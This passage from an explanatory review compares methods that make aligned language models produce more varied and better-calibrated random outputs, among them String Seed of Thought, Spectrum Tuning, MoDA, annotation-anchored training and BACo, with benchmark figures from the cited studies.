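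Asking for a list of responses also doesn't make aligned models as varied as base models. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked aligned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for several different stories in one reply. The stories were more varied than those from separate requests, but much less varied than the base models' stories.

In a game, verbalized sampling is only as unpredictable as the program that makes the draw. If the model gives rock, paper and scissors a probability of one third each, an ordinary random number generator can pick the move. Essentially the same prompt for probabilities worked for GPT-4o in the study by Jang and colleagues.

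### Computing a choice from a random-looking string

String Seed of Thought needs no outside program. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, tell a model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from the characters. Every character has a standard numerical code, so a model playing rock-paper-scissors can proceed as follows:

1. Write a string, such as "k7Qz".
2. Look up the codes of the four characters, which are 107, 55, 81 and 122.
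3. Add them to get 365.
4. Divide by 3 and keep the remainder, which is 2.
5. Play rock for a remainder of 0, paper for 1 and scissors for 2. Here the move is scissors.

The same string also works for uneven probabilities. To play rock 10% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 70%, the model can divide by 10 instead and play rock if the remainder is 0, paper if it is 1 or 2, and scissors if it is higher. Dividing 365 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, so the move is again scissors.

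Adding the codes reduces the effect of bias in individual characters. Suppose each character's code leaves a remainder of 0 half the time, and of 1 or 2 a quarter of the time each. The sum of two independent characters' codes then leaves 0 in 37.5% of cases, and the sum of four does so in 33.6%, very close to one third. GPT-4o failed in Jang and colleagues' test of a written sampling algorithm because the result depended entirely on one biased number. A long string gives the model many chances to vary, but this helps only if the model uses all of it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, sometimes used only the first character, which made its choices biased.

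Large models came close to the stated distributions. Misaki and Akiba measured the error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For an even choice among rock, paper and scissors, DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.106 to 0.005 and GPT-4o's from 0.061 to 0.007. An ordinary random number generator scored 0.003 with the same number of draws.

They also tested the method against ten strong rock-paper-scissors bots in matches of 100 rounds. Only the bots could see the earlier moves. With the string method, the model's wins and losses roughly balanced, so it was hard to exploit but did not exploit the bots. It scored lower when told simply to choose at random, and it lost consistently when left to choose freely. The bots had to learn from past moves, which made them weaker opponents than West and Potts's program, which had access to the model's probabilities.

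On NoveltyBench, the test of open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.19 different answers out of eight with the string method and 4.70 without it. The method also raised the utility score, which combines variety and quality, from 5.17 to 5.92. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 instead produced fewer different answers than the string method (5.57) but slightly higher utility (6.03).

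The method can fail badly in smaller models. *Forty Shades of Blue* tested it on Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled. Quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 0.46, and the answers became slightly more alike in meaning. When the prompt included the string instructions, the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 79.7% to 61.9%, although its average over seven benchmarks hardly changed. Misaki and Akiba warn that models below about 8 billion parameters may get the calculation wrong, and they don't recommend the method for questions with one right answer.

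### Training on a whole distribution

Developers can also change the model's own probabilities. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, showed early on that simple random choices need very little training. Instead of using one example answer per prompt, they trained on every acceptable answer and minimized

L = −Σ *p\**(*y*) log *p*(*y*),

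where *p\**(*y*) is the target probability of answer *y* and *p*(*y*) is the model's. The loss is lowest when the two distributions match. For an even choice from 1 to 10, the minimum is ln 10, or 2.30. A model that answers 5 in 60% of replies and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 2.85, so training pushes it to spread its probability.

After this training, the entropy of Llama-2-13B's picks of a number from 1 to 10 rose from 1.54 bits to 3.30, almost the maximum of 3.32. For baby names, where the target was a sample of 200 names, the number of different names in 1,000 answers rose from 129 to 490. Most of the model's answers were not among the 200.

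The training also carried over to other tasks. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained models on five of six kinds of random choice at a time, including fruits, dates and occupations, and entropy also rose on the sixth. A Llama-2 model trained on all six wrote more varied fictional biographies as well. It gave 211 of 1,000 people the birth year 1985, compared with 764 for the original model.

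Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that includes writing and reasoning, barely changed. The method therefore seems to restore unpredictability in short answers without undoing alignment, though MT-Bench is only one fairly coarse test. The method is hard to apply to stories because it needs a list or sample of acceptable answers.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, extended the approach to more than 90 tasks, including survey answers, poems and draws from numerical distributions. They started from base models. Each training text consists of a description *z* followed by many outputs in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs:

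L = −Σ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *z*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁).

(Some tasks also have an input before each output.) The model has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits it. For later outputs, it also has to learn from the earlier ones.

The table gives averages for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The first two rows come from 22 tasks where a program could check the answers, and the last row shows how far the models' probabilities were from target distributions in seven other datasets.

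| Measure | Spectrum Tuning | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different valid answers out of 100, description only | 36.7 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Different valid answers out of 100, description and three examples | 49.2 | 44.2 | 20.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from target | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.228 |

Spectrum Tuning therefore improves both diversity and fidelity. When prompts contained only a description, the tuned models gave about six times as many different valid answers as the base models, whose answers were mostly invalid. Their lead in diversity was much smaller when prompts included three examples, as was their lead in fidelity. The tuned models are a useful alternative to ordinary aligned models, but they have less general ability. On standard tests, they perform about as well as base models and usually worse than instruction-tuned models. They also often ignore requests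 such as "in five words".

Sorensen and colleagues also applied the same training to instruction-tuned models. The divergence was again 0.069, and the models gave nearly as many different valid answers. Instruction tuning had evidently not destroyed their ability to learn varied distributions. The comparison did not include general benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much of the earlier instruction tuning survived.

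### Rewarding good answers that differ

Preference tuning can favor variety if developers choose the training pairs differently. DivPO, for example, pairs a preferred answer that is good and rare with a rejected answer that is common and poor. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes another approach, which treats similarly good answers as ties instead of picking a winner. The paper's own method is for agents and tries to preserve several successful ways of completing a task.

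Reinforcement learning can compare a whole group of answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces a method called MoDA, in which one model answers each training prompt six times, with the instruction "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The reward for answer *i* is

*r*ᵢ = λ_q *q*ᵢ + λ_d *g*ᵢ *d*ᵢ + penalties,

where *q*ᵢ is a quality reward and *d*ᵢ measures the difference in meaning between the answer and the most similar of the other five. The weights λ_q and λ_d set the importance of each. The gate *g*ᵢ is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt, and 0 otherwise. A strange but poor answer therefore earns nothing for being different. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching to another language and bad formatting.

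Because MoDA compares the answers with each other, six copies of the same excellent answer earn no diversity reward.

The next table compares MoDA with DivPO and DARLING, a method that multiplies scores for quality and diversity. All the models started as Qwen3-8B. Diversity is the average difference in meaning on four sets of open-ended requests, and accuracy is the average on seven benchmarks.

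| Method | Reasoning | Diversity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Off | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, mixed data | Off | 0.312 | 57.9% |
| DARLING, real conversations | Off | 0.229 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | Off | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | Off | 0.419 | 73.2% |
| Original model | On | 0.174 | 75.8% |
| DivPO | On | 0.218 | 71.7% |
| MoDA | On | 0.695 | 76.8% |

MoDA raised both averages but lowered some individual scores. With reasoning on, accuracy in school mathematics fell from 90.3% to 83.9%, and the quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Some of the gains look too large to come from new knowledge. GLM-4-9B, another model trained with MoDA, rose from 21.8% to 84.9% in school mathematics, probably because the original model often failed to give its answers in a usable form.

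The diversity and accuracy figures also come from different prompts. MoDA's answers vary when the user supplies different role numbers, while the benchmark prompts include no role. This lets one model be consistent or varied as needed, but someone still has to choose the role at random, and an opponent who knew the role might find the answer easy to guess.

### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

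Springer and colleagues separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. If *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *z* a short description of its content, then

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ R(*z* | *x*) Q(*y* | *x*, *z*),

where the sum runs over the possible descriptions. Post-training should improve Q, the writing, but it often narrows R, the choice of content, as well. Their method, annotation-anchored training, is meant to leave R alone:

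- During pretraining, tags for features such as topic, location and people precede each passage, and the model learns to predict both the tags and the text.
- During SFT, every example answer has tags too, but the loss ignores them, so the model does not learn to imitate the examples' narrow range of subjects.
- When someone uses the model, it writes its own tags first and then an answer that fits them.

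For instance, one model wrote tags for Baghdad and a person named Mir Hussein, then began a fairy tale about a young woman drawn to a mysterious figure, while a model with ordinary SFT began with a girl named Alice whose heart was as vast as the ocean.

Springer and colleagues trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for ordinary SFT and annotation-anchored training. They measured the entropy of story features such as genre, location and the main character's name. For the largest models, entropy was 8.56 in the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 after annotation-anchored training, which closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary SFT and the base model. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 62.3% with annotation-anchored training and 62.4% with ordinary SFT. Accuracy in school mathematics was 36.4% and 35.4%, respectively.

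This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can keep its variety without losing accuracy, because the two versions had the same instruction data and similar pretraining. But the models were small and went through only SFT, not preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The method is also hard to apply to an existing model, because it works less well without tags in pretraining. Without them, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 7.06 for story variety, closer to ordinary SFT (6.64) than to the full method (7.67).

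Xu and colleagues propose PRISM, a method that works on existing models. PRISM trains the model on several different good answers to each prompt and adds random noise to its internal representation of a few formatting tokens. The model can learn to use the noise to choose among the answers. On story prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's diversity score rose from 30.2 to 41.4 and its quality score from 36.1 to 51.0. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave 30.9 for diversity and 43.7 for quality.

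In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, PRISM did at least as well as ordinary SFT on all eight mathematics and coding benchmarks. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 or 256 attempts succeeded, so these scores do not measure first-attempt accuracy.

PRISM's noise comes from software, but the model learns to use it through training. When Xu and colleagues added the same noise to a model trained with ordinary SFT, its stories became somewhat more varied, but their quality score fell from 43.7 to 40.5.

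### Passing the text between two models

A base model and its aligned version can also write an answer together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) call their method BACo in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They started from a difference between the base and aligned Llama-3-8B models. When each model answered each request from a set of real conversations ten times, the base model gave an average of 8.13 different answers and the aligned model 2.58. But a reward model scored the base model's answers at only 1.28 for quality on average, compared with 7.62 for the aligned model's.

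BACo chooses whether the base or aligned model writes next, and it switches only between words. In the most successful version, the aligned model writes if its most likely next token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, the base model writes if its most likely next token has a probability below a set threshold, and the aligned model writes if not.

With a threshold of 30%, for example, the base model might choose the word after "This summer, you could visit", because many places would fit and none would have a probability as high as 30%. After "the Grand", it might give "Canyon" a probability of 95%, so the aligned model would choose the next word. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text.

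To compare methods across many settings, Wang and colleagues plotted diversity against quality and measured the area under each curve. On NoveltyBench, BACo scored 0.474, while the aligned model at various temperatures scored 0.200 and the base model 0.142. Switching between the base and aligned models at random scored 0.451, so most of the gain comes from mixing them rather than from the switching rule. Mixing two aligned models scored only 0.014. Random switching mostly varied the wording, however, while the best rule also varied the meaning.

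Four people also compared BACo with the aligned model on 40 prompts. They found BACo's answers more diverse in 79% of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 64% on requests from real conversations, and rated their quality higher. The researchers chose settings at which the two systems had similar automatic quality scores, so BACo may not beat the aligned model at its best settings.

BACo requires both models and access to the base model's probabilities, which rules out most commercial systems. The base model, which has no safety training, also writes part of each answer. The study's two measures of quality, fluency and a reward model's score, don't directly test whether the combination still refuses dangerous requests.

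### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Property improved | Effect on quality or benchmarks | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized sampling | Diversity | No loss of accuracy or safety reported | A program to draw one answer |
| String Seed of Thought | Fidelity, unpredictability, diversity | Good in large models, severe loss of quality in one 8B model | A model that can do the calculation |
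| Training on diffuse distributions | Diversity and fidelity in short answers | MT-Bench nearly unchanged | A list or sample of good answers |
| Spectrum Tuning | Diversity, fidelity | Usually below instruction-tuned models | A base model |
| MoDA | Diversity | Higher average, some losses with reasoning on | A different role for each answer |
| Annotation-anchored training | Diversity | Average within about a point of ordinary SFT | Tags in the pretraining data |
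| BACo | Diversity | Good ratings on open-ended requests | Both the base and aligned models |

### Repairs and workarounds

A prompt or an outside random number generator does not change the model's weights, so any bias DeepSeek-R1 shows when simply asked for a move will return whenever the prompt omits the string instructions. The success of verbalized sampling shows that aligned models can still produce many alternatives to their usual answer, but not that developers could have taught the same skills without narrowing the model.

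String Seed of Thought is also a workaround, but it is more informative because the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. Aligned models can evidently still spread their probability widely when they write meaningless strings, so post-training seems to have narrowed particular kinds of answers rather than removed randomness everywhere.

Training remedies are better evidence against an unavoidable trade-off between variety and good benchmark scores because they change the model itself. Annotation-anchored training caused little, if any, loss of accuracy, and training Llama-2 to choose numbers evenly did little, if any, damage to its conversation. Skobelev and colleagues add that ordinary SFT can restore human levels of variety when the examples come from enough people.

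These counterexamples answer only part of the question West and Potts raised. None of the training studies tested the same model on all three of random numbers, competitive games and a full set of benchmarks. The most relevant experiment on random numbers used models from 2023 and early 2024, and annotation-anchored training has not yet been tested with the reinforcement learning that recent models go through.

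Sorensen and colleagues still think developers may need separate models because giving the best single answer may conflict too deeply with covering many answers. MoDA offers some evidence against that, since the same weights gave more accurate answers on average without a role and more varied ones with different roles.
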